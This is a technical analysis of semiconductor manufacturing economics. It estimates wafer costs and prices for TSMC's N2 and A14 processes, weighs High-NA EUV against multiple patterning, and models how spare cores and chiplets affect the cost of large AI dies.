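Wafer cost is what the manufacturer spends to make a wafer. The customer pays the wafer price, which also includes the manufacturer's margin. On a new process, the largest part of the cost is depreciation, which spreads the purchase price of the machines and buildings over their years of use.

International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm, estimates that a factory for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion for a 3 nm process and $28 billion for a 2 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Machines make up about 80% of the initial cost of a factory, by the estimate of Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Suppose the machines last five years, the buildings last twenty, and the 2 nm factory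 runs full, at 600,000 wafers a year. Depreciation per wafer is then

machines: 0.8 × $28 billion/(5 × 600,000) ≈ $7,500

buildings: 0.2 × $28 billion/(20 × 600,000) ≈ $500

The total is about $7,900 per wafer before rounding, compared with $5,700 for the 3 nm factory. If the 2 nm factory ran at 80% of capacity, the total would rise to $9,900, because fewer wafers would share the same depreciation.

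The cost of a wafer also includes running costs. Patel and Ahmad attribute more than 60% of running costs to materials, chemicals, machine maintenance and energy, but give no total. If the gross margin is assumed to be 55%, a wafer that sells for $30,000 costs roughly $13,500 to make.

| Part of a $30,000 N2 wafer | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of machines | $7,500 |
| Depreciation of buildings | $500 |
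| Materials, chemicals, maintenance and energy | $3,300 |
| Labour and other running costs | $2,200 |
| Manufacturer's margin | $16,500 |

The same method can test the reported N2 prices. At a 55% margin, a $20,000 N3 wafer costs $9,000 to make. If only depreciation rises on N2, by about $2,300, the wafer costs $11,300 and the same margin gives a price of $25,000. If every other cost also rises by 40%, in line with the cost of the factory, the price is $28,000. A price of $30,000 would require even higher running costs or a larger margin. TSMC could probably get a larger margin while its rivals' yields remain much lower.

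Wafer cost falls steeply once the machines are fully depreciated. In this example, it would drop from $13,500 to about $6,000 after five years, though the manufacturer could leave the price unchanged. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) therefore models cost and price separately and adjusts cost for a factory's size, age and country.

### How solid the factory estimates are

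IBS attributes the extra $8 billion for a 2 nm factory to additional EUV machines, which is hard to reconcile with their price. The machines cost about $200 million each, so $8 billion would buy 40. Even if each processed only 50 wafers an hour, they could add about 29 EUV exposures to every wafer. N3E, the main version of TSMC's N3 process, has only 19 EUV layers in total.

Much of the money probably goes to other equipment. Bajarin (2026) writes in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but that nanosheet transistors and backside power delivery make much of it obsolete. Bajarin puts the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for N5 and $28–30 billion for N2 and A16. The N2 figure agrees with IBS's, although the two estimates may not be independent.

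TSMC's spending in Arizona lets us compare two generations at one site. Patel and Ahmad report that in 2022 the company planned to spend $40 billion there on capacity for 20,000 N5 wafers and 30,000 N3 wafers a month. The N5 budget was $12 billion, or $13 billion if rumours of an overrun were right, which leaves $27–28 billion for N3. Capacity for one wafer a month therefore costs $600,000–650,000 on N5 and $900,000–933,000 on N3, a rise of 38 to 55%.

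Those amounts are about twice the $400,000 per monthly wafer that IBS's estimate implies for 3 nm. The Arizona N5 budget covers all spending through 2029, while estimates for new factories usually cover only initial construction. Patel and Ahmad warn that the same mismatch makes American factories look far more expensive than Taiwanese ones. The ratio between N5 and N3 is more useful than the absolute amounts.

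Machine prices can also change after a factory estimate is published. In July 2026, *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML wanted to charge more for its standard EUV machines, which could cost TSMC billions of dollars. The effect on each wafer would be small. A $200 million machine that lasts five years and processes 100 wafers an hour adds $46 of depreciation per exposure. For the 19 EUV layers of N3E, that is about $870 a wafer, so a 20% increase in the machine's price would add about $175.

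### Masks and design

Masks and design are fixed costs, which a customer pays once for each chip design regardless of how many wafers it buys. If a full set of masks costs $30 million, it adds $10,000 per wafer for a product that needs 3,000 wafers, but only $300 per wafer for one that needs 100,000.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a participant in an industry discussion says the market can tolerate more expensive masks for now because demand for GPUs and high-bandwidth memory is so strong. The participant worries about specialised chips, whose small markets spread the cost of masks over fewer wafers.

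The most-quoted design cost for a 2 nm chip is $725 million. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* takes this figure from the Taiwanese newspaper China Times and says it could be the full cost of developing and preparing such a chip. The article gives no method, so it is unclear how much of the $725 million is for software or for circuits that a company could reuse from an earlier chip.

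If the figure is right, a designer that sells one million large dies has to recover $725 on each, nearly as much as the silicon costs on N2. At ten million dies, the amount falls to $73 each. Nvidia can easily spread this cost over its sales, but for a start-up the cost may be a good reason to stay on an older process.

### High-NA EUV or several exposures

A manufacturer can print the finest layers with several exposures on standard (low-NA) EUV machines or with one exposure on a High-NA machine. A High-NA machine costs $380–400 million, roughly twice as much as a low-NA one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*.

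IBM has made the most useful public comparison of High-NA and low-NA costs, based on simulations and experiments at a High-NA laboratory in the Netherlands. Luciana Meli presented it at a lithography conference in 2025. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) reports that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one low-NA exposure, but a sequence of four low-NA masks costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA pass.

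These results give a rough break-even point. If one low-NA exposure costs 1 unit, a High-NA exposure costs 2.5 and the four-mask sequence costs 4.25 to 5.25. The four exposures cost 4 units, so the extra deposition and etching cost 0.25 to 1.25 in total. The table assumes the same extra cost per mask for shorter sequences.

| Low-NA masks replaced | Cost with low-NA | Cost with High-NA |
|---|---|---|
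| 2 | 2.1–2.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.2–3.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.25–5.25 | 2.5 |

High-NA is clearly cheaper only when it replaces three or more masks. Intel did this on one metal layer, where a single High-NA exposure replaced three low-NA exposures and a process of more than 40 steps. But Patel and Koch count only about three layers, out of roughly a hundred in Intel's next process, 14A, on which High-NA would save money.

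The saving per wafer is therefore small. Replacing three masks saves 0.7 to 1.4 units per layer, or about 2 to 4 units over three layers. At $46 a unit, that is $100–200 on a wafer that sells for around $30,000. A full exposure also involves resist, power and servicing, but even if these tripled the cost per unit, the saving would be at most 2% of the wafer's price. High-NA's effects on yield and schedule matter more to a forecast than its effect on wafer cost.

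Intel and SemiAnalysis disagree about the two-mask case. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, calculated that two low-NA exposures would cost less than one High-NA exposure until about 2030. They argue that each of the two exposures prints a looser pattern and so needs a lower dose, which lets the machine run at nearly full speed. They also note that ASML presented High-NA as cheaper per wafer in 2020 but by 2021 claimed only that it was less complex.

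Mark Phillips, who directs lithography hardware at Intel, replied that High-NA is cost-effective for the finest layers if a manufacturer designs its process around it, in remarks reproduced in *High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning*. Imec's *High NA EUV lithography* supports part of this view, reporting that a High-NA machine's sharper image reduced the dose for holes at 29 nm pitch by about 60%. Both sides could be right about dose, because High-NA needs less light than low-NA to print the same fine pattern, but double patterning doesn't have to print that pattern in one exposure.

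Intel has also studied directed self-assembly as a way to lower the dose. A factory prints a rough guide pattern and coats it with a polymer that, when heated, arranges itself into clean, even lines. *Intel's 14A Magic Bullet* (Patel and Koch, 2024) estimates that this could halve the dose. That matters because the machine loses more than $150,000 in value every day. The paper also notes that the technique has not moved beyond research in over a decade, so it is not safe to assume that a process due before 2030 will use it.

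IBM found that a single High-NA exposure may not reliably print the small gaps between the ends of metal lines. Low-NA sequences use a separate mask to cut these gaps. Patel and Koch note that High-NA may need an additional etching technique, which would offset some of the saving.

Larger masks would make High-NA more cost-competitive. Intel says a mask twice the present size would make a High-NA machine 23 to 50% more productive. If the machine's price stayed the same, a High-NA exposure would cost 1.7 to 2.0 units, less than even a two-mask sequence. But TSMC and ASML don't expect such masks in production before 2033.

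### Why Intel and TSMC chose differently

Intel adopted High-NA before it had to. It has said that even 14A is feasible without High-NA, and the 18A layers it now prints with High-NA can also run on its older machines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports equal yields for the two methods and quotes Intel's head of manufacturing as saying that the High-NA machines are increasing output. Intel had already paid for these machines, so using them on a few production layers costs it little and provides experience before 14A.

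TSMC, by contrast, chose not to use High-NA for A14. Kevin Zhang said in April 2025 that the company could move from N2 to A14 without it and keep the number of processing steps similar (van Gerven, 2025, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*). A year later TSMC extended the decision to A13 and A12, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that Zhang called High-NA machines "very, very expensive".

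Cost gives TSMC a strong reason to wait on High-NA EUV. It owns many low-NA machines, and those that have fully depreciated are cheap to run for an extra exposure. Futurum Group's *Will Intel Foundry's High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* makes this point but also argues that Intel is gaining experience TSMC will later need. Even so, Wei said in June 2026 that TSMC had already bought High-NA machines, according to TrendForce.

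Other manufacturers are also spending cautiously. Huang (2026) reports in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that only ten High-NA machines were operating by September 2026, at four customers. Lillian Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* that Samsung's debate is now less about yield than about whether the investment would pay off.

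TSMC's choice not to use High-NA on A14 is good for large AI dies, because an 800 mm² die needs no stitching and the lithography shouldn't cause a sudden jump in wafer cost. Intel and ASML say that stitching on High-NA layers carries no penalty, since the High-NA machine aligned layers to within 0.6 nm of those from a low-NA machine. Patel and Koch doubt that chip designers will accept stitching so readily, and expect at least some layout restrictions near the seam.

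### Reported wafer prices

| Process | Price per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N5 family | $16,000–17,000 | HWCooling for N5 in 2020; Epoch AI for 4NP |
| N3 | $18,000–20,000 | China Times, IBS |
| N2 | $25,000–30,000 | projections from before production began |
| A16 | up to $45,000 | rumour, from China Times |
| A14 | $30,000–45,000 | assumption |

None of these prices comes from TSMC, and large customers probably negotiate discounts. The N3 figure was already in dispute when the process was new. Patel and Ahmad rejected rumours of a $20,000 price and had heard instead that N3E would cost about 35% more than N5. Adding 35% to the $16,000 estimate for N5 gives $21,600, so N3E could cost less than $20,000 only if N5 wafers sold for less than about $14,800.

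HWCooling describes a 50% increase in wafer prices every two years as the expected pace. Reported prices have risen less regularly, by 67% from 10 nm to 7 nm, 60% from 7 nm to 5 nm, and only 13 to 25% from 5 nm to 3 nm. The increase from N3 to N2 is between 25 and 67%, depending on where each price falls within its reported range.

The $45,000 for A16 is the least reliable figure in the table, because China Times reported only that TSMC was considering charging up to that much. It is still a sensible upper limit for A14, which doesn't have the added cost of backside power delivery. TSMC is unlikely to sell A14 wafers for less than N2 wafers, so $30,000 is a reasonable lower limit. The central value below is $36,000, 20% more than the higher N2 price.

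### How much denser each process is

A higher wafer price is worthwhile if enough extra transistors fit on the wafer. Manufacturers usually advertise the density of logic alone, and logic shrinks faster than the rest of the chip.

| Step | Density gain | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 84% advertised, about 52% measured | logic |
| N5 to N3E | up to 56% | best case for logic |
| N5 to N3E | about 30% | typical mixed chip |
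| N3 to N2 | about 15% | mixed chip |
| N2 to A14 | more than 20% | logic |
| A14 to A13 | about 6% | direct shrink |

The first three rows are from Patel and Ahmad, who cite the newsletter Angstronomics for the measured N5 figure. The A14 gain is from *TSMC Unveils Next-Generation A14 Process* (TSMC, 2025). Some new versions of a process are hardly denser than earlier ones. TSMC says N2U, due in 2028, will fit only 2 to 3% more logic into the same area than N2P, an earlier version of N2. Customers would choose it mainly for its speed or lower power use.

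The typical chip gains less because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. An N5 memory cell covers 0.021 µm². TSMC shrank this by only 5%, to 0.0199 µm², in N3B, the first version of N3, then went back to 0.021 µm² in N3E because the smaller cell hurt yield. N2's SRAM holds about 38 megabits per square millimetre, but that is only about 20% more than the 31.8 that Patel and Ahmad calculate for N5, two full generations earlier.

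For example, a die might be 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits by area. If the logic becomes 20% denser on A14 and nothing else shrinks, the same chip needs 92% of its former area, so its average density rises by only 9%. A wafer price increase of more than 9% would then raise the cost per transistor.

### Cost per transistor from N3 to N2

The cost per transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer price/(transistors per wafer × yield)

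From N3 to N2, the number of transistors per wafer rises by about 15%. If yield is equal and an N3 wafer costs $20,000, the cost per transistor changes by a factor of

($30,000/$20,000)/1.15 ≈ 1.30

for a $30,000 N2 wafer, and 1.09 for a $25,000 one. N2 would have to cost $23,000 or less for transistors to become no more expensive. If N3 wafers cost $18,000 instead, the increase is 21 to 45%.

The cost of an SRAM bit rises more over two generations. It increases by 31 to 57% from N5, at $16,000 per wafer, to N2, at $25,000–30,000. A designer who needs more memory on the chip therefore gains little from moving that memory to N2.

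IBS expected the cost of an Apple phone processor to rise from $50 on 3 nm to $85 on 2 nm. Tom's Hardware assumed 586 dies of 105 mm² per wafer and an 85% yield, and calculated costs of about $40 and $60. IBS's figures would require yields of 68% and 60%, which are low for such a small die. IBS may have included packaging and testing, but a forecaster who used $85 as the cost of the silicon alone would overestimate it.

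### The 800 mm² die on N2 and A14

The base-case die costs $443 at 60% yield on a $17,000 wafer. The next table shows the cost of the same area on newer processes, using the central yields projected for A14, which are 36% at launch, 56% after a year and 62% after two years. TSMC's charts suggest that N2 is improving at least as well as its predecessor, so it is fair to assume the same yields for N2. A wafer again holds 64 dies.

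| Process and wafer price | At launch | After one year | After two years | Same circuitry as the base-case die, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2, $25,000 | $1,085 | $698 | $630 | $448 |
| N2, $30,000 | $1,302 | $837 | $756 | $538 |
| A14, $36,000 | $1,563 | $1,004 | $907 | $538 |
| A14, $45,000 | $1,953 | $1,256 | $1,134 | $673 |

The last column divides the cost of the die by how much circuitry it can hold relative to 4NP. Nvidia's 4NP process is in the N4 branch of the N5 family, and N4 takes up 6% less area than N5. A typical chip therefore gains about 22% in density from 4NP to N3E, compared with 30% from N5 to N3E. N2 adds another 15% and A14 another 20%, so the same area holds 1.4 times as much circuitry on N2 as on 4NP, and 1.7 times as much on A14.

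In the central case, two years after A14's launch, the circuitry of a base-case die would cost 21% more than it does on 4NP. It would cost about the same at $30,000 a wafer and 52% more at $45,000. The 20% density gain may be too high for a die with a lot of SRAM. Using the 9% gain calculated for the mixed chip would raise the $538 to about $590.

At launch, an A14 die in the central case costs $1,563, about 3.5 times as much as in the base case, and has 1.7 times as much circuitry. A buyer who waits a year saves $559 per die, and waiting a second year saves only another $97.

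### Do transistors still get cheaper?

For decades the cost per transistor fell by about 30% with each generation. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the decline had stopped at 28 nm. Milind Shah of Google later showed at an industry conference that the cost has been flat or rising since then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

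Reported wafer prices suggest that cost per transistor instead fell slowly after 28 nm. HWCooling lists $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014 and $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer in 2020, or 5.3 times as much. Nvidia made graphics chips of about 600 mm² in both process families. The 28 nm chip, GM200, has 8 billion transistors, and the 5 nm-class chip, AD102, has 76 billion, or 9.5 times as many. At equal yield, each transistor on the newer chip costs 44% less. Over four generations, that is an average fall of about 13% per generation, less than half the old rate.

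This comparison also has weaknesses. The 28 nm process was mature and cheap by 2014, while the 5 nm price is from that process's first year. Transistor counts also depend on the design, because regular blocks of memory pack more tightly than complicated logic. But the calculation makes it hard to argue that transistor costs haven't fallen at all since 28 nm.

Estimates for more recent processes differ for similar reasons.

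| Estimate | Step | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Reported prices, advertised density | N7 to N5 | −13% |
| Reported prices, measured density | N7 to N5 | +5% |
| Patel and Ahmad, best case for logic | N5 to N3E | −13% |
| Patel and Ahmad, typical chip | N5 to N3E | +4% |
| Reported prices, mixed chip | N3 to N2 | +9% to +45% |
| Bajarin, large AI die | N5 to A16 | about +100% |

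Whether the estimated cost per transistor falls or rises from N7 to N5 depends on whether the calculation uses TSMC's advertised density or the measured one. For the next step, it depends on the type of circuit. In Patel and Ahmad's best case, transistors per dollar increase by 15%, which is equivalent to a 13% fall in cost per transistor. They call even that the weakest improvement from a major process in more than fifty years.

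Bajarin estimates that the cost of a billion transistors roughly doubles, from $5.40 on N5 to about $11 on A16. This estimate is the most pessimistic but also the most relevant to AI chips, because it includes the yield of a large die. The N5 figure is believable. Each B200 die has about 104 billion transistors, so it would cost $562 at that rate. On a $17,000 wafer, that implies a yield of 47%, which is within Epoch AI's range of 40 to 70%.

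The $11 figure is more doubtful. If an 800 mm² die on A16 held 1.4 times as many transistors as a B200 die, it would cost about $1,600 at that rate. On a $45,000 wafer, the yield would have to be 44%, which is reasonable for a young process. On a $30,000 wafer, it would have to be only 29%. The figure therefore seems to require either a wafer price near the top of the rumoured range or a very poor yield. Bajarin acknowledges that the level is quite uncertain and claims to be confident only that the cost per transistor is rising.

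Comparing a new process with a mature one also makes the increase look larger. At equal maturity, moving from a $20,000 N3 wafer to a $30,000 N2 wafer raises the cost per transistor by 30%. If N2 is at launch with a D0 of 0.15, and N3 has improved to 0.065 over two years, the increase is 41% for a 100 mm² phone chip and 125% for an 800 mm² AI die. These estimates all use the same wafer prices and transistor densities, so the increase above 30% comes from N2's lower yield and should mostly disappear as N2 matures.

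A wafer's price and its manufacturing cost can also move in opposite directions, especially once a factory's machines are fully depreciated. An analyst who models manufacturing cost may then find that transistors are still getting cheaper while wafer buyers are paying more per transistor. The wafer price is the right measure for forecasting accelerator costs, since it is what companies such as Nvidia pay.

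Manufacturers mostly avoid discussing cost per transistor. TSMC's announcements of A14 and A13 list gains in density, speed and power use but don't give this figure. TSMC does say it wants to limit costs. In a joint announcement (TSMC, 2026), it and ASML promise that larger masks will make future chips "more cost-effective". That would be an improvement over High-NA with today's masks, so it doesn't imply that transistors will get cheaper.

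Economists such as Kenneth Flamm use price indexes, which track chip prices after adjusting for quality. If a new processor costs the same as its predecessor but is faster or uses less power, the index falls, even if each transistor costs more to make. An index of finished-chip prices also includes the chip designer's profit, so it can rise during a shortage even if manufacturing costs don't change.

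TSMC says A14 will run up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. If a die holds 20% more transistors and each runs 15% faster, it can do up to 38% more work. At equal yield, a customer could then pay up to $41,400 for an A14 wafer, compared with $30,000 for N2, without computation becoming more expensive. Counting only the extra transistors, the limit would be $36,000. Getting the full gain in speed, though, would take about 20% more power per die, and the customer would have to supply that power and remove the heat.

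## Reducing yield loss in large chips with spare cores and chiplets

The estimate of $1,563 for an 800 mm² A14 die at launch assumes that a single defect makes the whole die worthless, which is too pessimistic for most AI chips. Designers add spare circuits so that a defective die may still be usable, or split the design into smaller dies, called chiplets, so that each defect ruins less silicon. Both methods use extra area, and chiplets can also fail during assembly.

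### Spare cores in a GPU

The die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 mm² and has 144 identical cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors. The fastest version of the H100 uses 132 of them, according to NVIDIA (2022). Nvidia can therefore sell a die as its top product even if up to 12 of its cores are faulty. On better dies it switches off working cores, so that every chip of this version has the same number.

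Suppose for now that the cores fill the entire die, so that each has an area a of 5.65 mm² and a defect ruins only the core it lands on. A core then fails with probability q = 1 − exp(−a·D0), or 0.56% at a D0 of 0.1 per cm². If cores fail independently, the number of faulty cores on a die follows the binomial distribution, and the chance that at most k of n cores are faulty is

P(at most k faulty) = Σ C(n, i)·q^i·(1 − q)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k

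Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i cores fail, and the rest of the term is the probability that exactly those cores fail.

| Faulty cores allowed, out of 144 | D0 = 0.1 | D0 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect die) | 44% | 4% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 95% | 37% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 12 | almost 100% | 99.997% |

Twelve spare cores are far more than random defects require, even at the defect density of 0.4 that Intel disclosed for 18A before production. Nvidia probably has other reasons for including them. Switching off cores that are too slow or leak too much current reduces parametric loss. The H100 also has 66 working pairs of cores out of 72, which suggests that Nvidia switches cores off in pairs, so one fault may disable two. Nvidia also has to announce a core count before it knows how good the yield will be.

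A cheaper version of the H100 has 114 working cores, and Nvidia's specification allows these to be spread across "7 or 8" of the die's eight clusters. If a defect in a cluster's shared circuits disabled the whole cluster, Nvidia could not sell the die as the top product but could still sell it as the cheaper version.

Spare cores take up space that could otherwise be used for computing. *Theseus* (2024), a study of how to design very large AI chips, therefore calls the share of spare cores a critical choice. On the H100, 8% of the cores are spares.

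### Where a defect is still fatal

Cores don't fill the whole die. Caches, memory controllers and the on-chip network take up perhaps as much as half of it, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by a company that makes wafer-sized AI chips. If nothing can replace a faulty circuit in that area, the usable yield is

usable yield = exp(−A_fatal·D0) × P(at most k faulty cores)

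where A_fatal is the area in which any defect kills the die. For the H100's die, with half the area fatal and 12 spare cores, the usable yield is 67% at a D0 of 0.1 and 20% at 0.4. That is much better than the 44% and 4% for perfect dies, but nearly all the remaining loss comes from the fatal area, so even more spare cores would hardly help. A designer who wants a higher yield has to make the other circuits repairable as well. Nvidia has partly done so, since the H100 uses only 50 of the die's 60 MB of second-level cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers.

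Salvage has a large effect on cost in the central A14 case, with α = 3, a $36,000 wafer and enough spares for every repairable fault.

| Share of the 800 mm² die where any defect is fatal | At launch | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36%, $1,563 | 56%, $1,004 | 62%, $907 |
| 50% | 58%, $972 | 74%, $762 | 78%, $722 |
| 25% | 75%, $749 | 86%, $657 | 88%, $639 |

Making half the die repairable cuts the cost per chip at launch by 38%, about as much as a year of yield learning does. But the salvaged chip has fewer working cores. If it has 8% fewer than the full design, as the H100 does, the cost per working core falls by about a third.

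TSMC projected a D0 of about 0.06 for N5. With half the die repairable, the same calculation gives a usable yield of 79%, but Epoch AI estimates that the B200's dies yield 40 to 70%. This casts some doubt on the base case, because either Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat low or these dies have more defects or less repairable area than assumed here.

### A chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras takes redundancy much further. Its third-generation chip, WSE-3, is a 46,225 mm² square that takes up most of a wafer. At a D0 of 0.1, it would have about 46 defects on average, and the chance of it having none would be roughly one in 10²⁰.

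Cerebras made this practical with very small cores, each about 0.05 mm², so a defect in one wastes very little silicon. The chip has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active, and spare connections let signals go around a faulty core. The newer WSE-3 Turbo has the same area and number of active cores, according to the company's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*.

WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* explains that on the first-generation chip, a nearby spare replaced each faulty core and redundant links restored the regular grid, so software didn't have to account for the fault. That chip set aside only 1 to 1.5% of its cores as spares, compared with 7% on WSE-3. Random defects would ruin only about 46 of WSE-3's cores, but each faulty core needs a spare close by, so the chip needs many more spares than it has faults.

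Cerebras claims that a wafer of H100-sized dies loses 164 times as much silicon to defects as its own WSE-3 chip does. The calculation multiplies the number of defects by the area of one core, which gives 361 mm² for the GPUs and 2.2 mm² for WSE-3. Part of the difference arises because the GPU wafer in the comparison has more silicon, and per unit of area the ratio is about 130. The comparison also puts 72 dies on the GPU wafer, while the usual formula gives 63. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) repeats the 164 figure but uses the same inputs, so it isn't independent evidence.

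The ratio is also a poor guide to cost. Those 361 mm² are only 0.6% of the area of the GPU dies, so eliminating the loss would save very little. Both companies disable far more cores than defects require, leaving 93% in use on the WSE-3 and 92% on the H100.

Most of all, the wafer-sized chip needs a very small fatal area, meaning the area where a single defect would disable the whole chip. For half of all wafers to work at a defect density (D0) of 0.1 per cm², that area could be no more than about 690 mm², or 1.5% of the chip. Memory and wiring therefore need redundancy almost everywhere. Cerebras says such components can be made fault-tolerant, but admits that a cluster of defects could still disable a whole chip.

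Cerebras also says its yields are comparable to those of GPUs, but gives no percentage. In the base case, where 60% of large dies work, a wafer provides about 28,000 mm² of active GPU silicon. A working WSE-3 has about 43,000 mm². Cerebras therefore gets more usable silicon per wafer only if at least two thirds of its chips work.

Packaging was a separate problem. WikiChip Fuse reports that the silicon and the circuit board expanded by such different amounts that the stress caused cracks, so Cerebras had to design its own connector and assembly tools. Few other companies would find it worthwhile to design their own.

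Software can also tolerate faults that the hardware doesn't hide. *TEMP* (2025) presents a method for spreading an AI model over an imperfect wafer-sized chip. The method kept nearly 80% of peak throughput with a quarter of the cores faulty, but performance dropped sharply once 35% of the links had failed. Spare links may therefore be as important as spare cores on such a chip.

To build a processor on this scale, Tesla instead tested separate dies and assembled only the good ones, according to *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of such designs. That made faulty dies easier to deal with, but data moved more slowly between dies than across a continuous wafer. Chiplets involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

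### One large die or four small ones

A designer can replace one 800 mm² die with four 200 mm² dies joined in a package. Each small die is more likely to work than the large one, but all four have to work. Under the Poisson model, the chance that four untested small dies are all good is exp(−2·D0)^4 = exp(−8·D0), the same as for the large die. With clustered defects, the chance is lower for the four small dies. At a D0 of 0.08 and α = 3, the large die yields 56%, while four small dies picked at random from different wafers all work 54% of the time.

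The saving comes from testing the chiplets before assembly, so that the factory can combine the good ones. A defect wastes 200 mm² of silicon on a chiplet, compared with 800 mm² on a large die. Small dies also fit the round wafer better. A wafer holds 306 chiplets, enough for 76 sets of four, but only 64 large dies.

The next table shows the cost of 800 mm² of usable silicon from a $36,000 A14 wafer, before packaging. It uses the defect densities from the central case one year after launch and from the pessimistic case at launch.

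| Design | D0 = 0.08 | D0 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| One die, no spares | $1,000 | $3,280 |
| Four dies, no spares | $550 | $810 |
| One die, half repairable | $760 | $1,540 |
| Four dies, half repairable | $510 | $630 |

Without spares, chiplets cut the cost by 45% at the lower density and 75% at the higher. With spares on both designs, the savings shrink to 33% and 59%, because salvage already recovers many of the same dies.

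A forecast for a chip with both spare cores and chiplets also depends much less on defect density. Raising that density from 0.08 to 0.30 more than triples the cost of the plain large die, but adds less than a quarter to the cost of four repairable chiplets. Companies could therefore use a new process for AI chips earlier than the yield of defect-free 800 mm² dies would suggest. Chiplets of this size would fit the smaller exposure field of High-NA EUV without stitching.

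Nvidia nevertheless built the B200 from two dies close to the reticle limit. On a $17,000 wafer with a D0 of 0.08, splitting one repairable large die into four would save about $120, before the costs of connecting and assembling the pieces. That is probably too little to justify slower communication between more dies. Using two dies mainly lets Nvidia make the B200 larger than a single exposure could print.

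### Interfaces, testing and the best chiplet size

Wherever two chiplets connect, both need circuits to send and receive signals, and these circuits take up area. Graening, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who developed *ChipletPart*, a program that divides designs into chiplets, warn that such overheads can cancel the savings from splitting a chip.

These costs limit how small chiplets should be. This example assumes a strip of interface circuits 0.5 mm wide around each chiplet and a cost of $20 to test and attach each one. On the same $36,000 wafer, without spares, the total cost of the 800 mm² design is as follows.

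| Number of chiplets | D0 = 0.08 | D0 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interface strip) | $1,020 | $3,300 |
| 2 | $830 | $1,720 |
| 4 | $730 | $1,090 |
| 9 | $780 | $930 |
| 16 | $930 | $1,010 |

The cheapest design has four chiplets at the lower defect density and nine at the higher one. More defects make large dies more wasteful, so paying for more interfaces and assembly steps becomes worthwhile. The $20 is a guess, and a higher figure would favour fewer chiplets.

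Graening and colleagues studied the same question with their more detailed CATCH model, also for an 800 mm² processor. On a 3 nm process at the model's default defect density, they found the lowest cost with nine chiplets of about 88 mm². The best chiplet size was different at each of three defect densities on that process. At 40 nm, where silicon costs about an eighth as much per square millimetre, the best design had four chiplets of 200 mm², because wasting cheaper silicon adds less to the cost than additional interfaces do.

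That default of 0.5 defects per cm² is high for a mature process, so the nine-chiplet result applies best to an immature one. A designer who expects a D0 below 0.1 should probably choose larger chiplets.

Thorough tests catch more bad chiplets but take longer on expensive machines. No test finds every fault, and a single bad chiplet can ruin a package full of good ones. Suppose 58% of chiplets work and the test catches 95% of the bad ones. About 3.5% of the chiplets that pass are then faulty, so 13% of four-chiplet packages contain at least one bad chiplet. Catching 99% would reduce this to 3%. For sixteen chiplets on an immature 3 nm process, CATCH reports that total cost was lowest at 95% test coverage and highest at 50%, because of the cost of scrapped packages.

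*Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* estimates that going from 24 to 48 cores raises a processor's cost by more than 300% if it is built as a single die, but by only 100% if it is built from six chiplets. The cost per core therefore more than doubles on the single die and stays the same with chiplets. The paper also finds that chiplet packages have shorter working lives because they have more connections that can fail, so a chip that is cheaper to make may not be cheaper per year of use.

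### When a finished package fails

A package yield below 100% raises the effective cost of everything in the package. If a fraction Y of packages work, each working package costs 1/Y times as much as its dies, memory and assembly. A 98% yield adds 2% to the cost, and an 80% yield adds 25%.

A teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the B200's two GPU dies. A failed package wastes all these parts, and the memory costs more than the logic, according to Epoch AI.

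In May 2026 TSMC said the yield of its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages had exceeded 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). By August several customers' AI products were consistently above 98%, and some reached 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). These figures presumably cover only assembly losses, since dies that fail their own tests are never packaged. Chang and Chao also mention reports of about 90% yield for Intel's competing EMIB-T packaging. At that yield, a customer would pay for about 9% more dies and memory per working package than at 98%.

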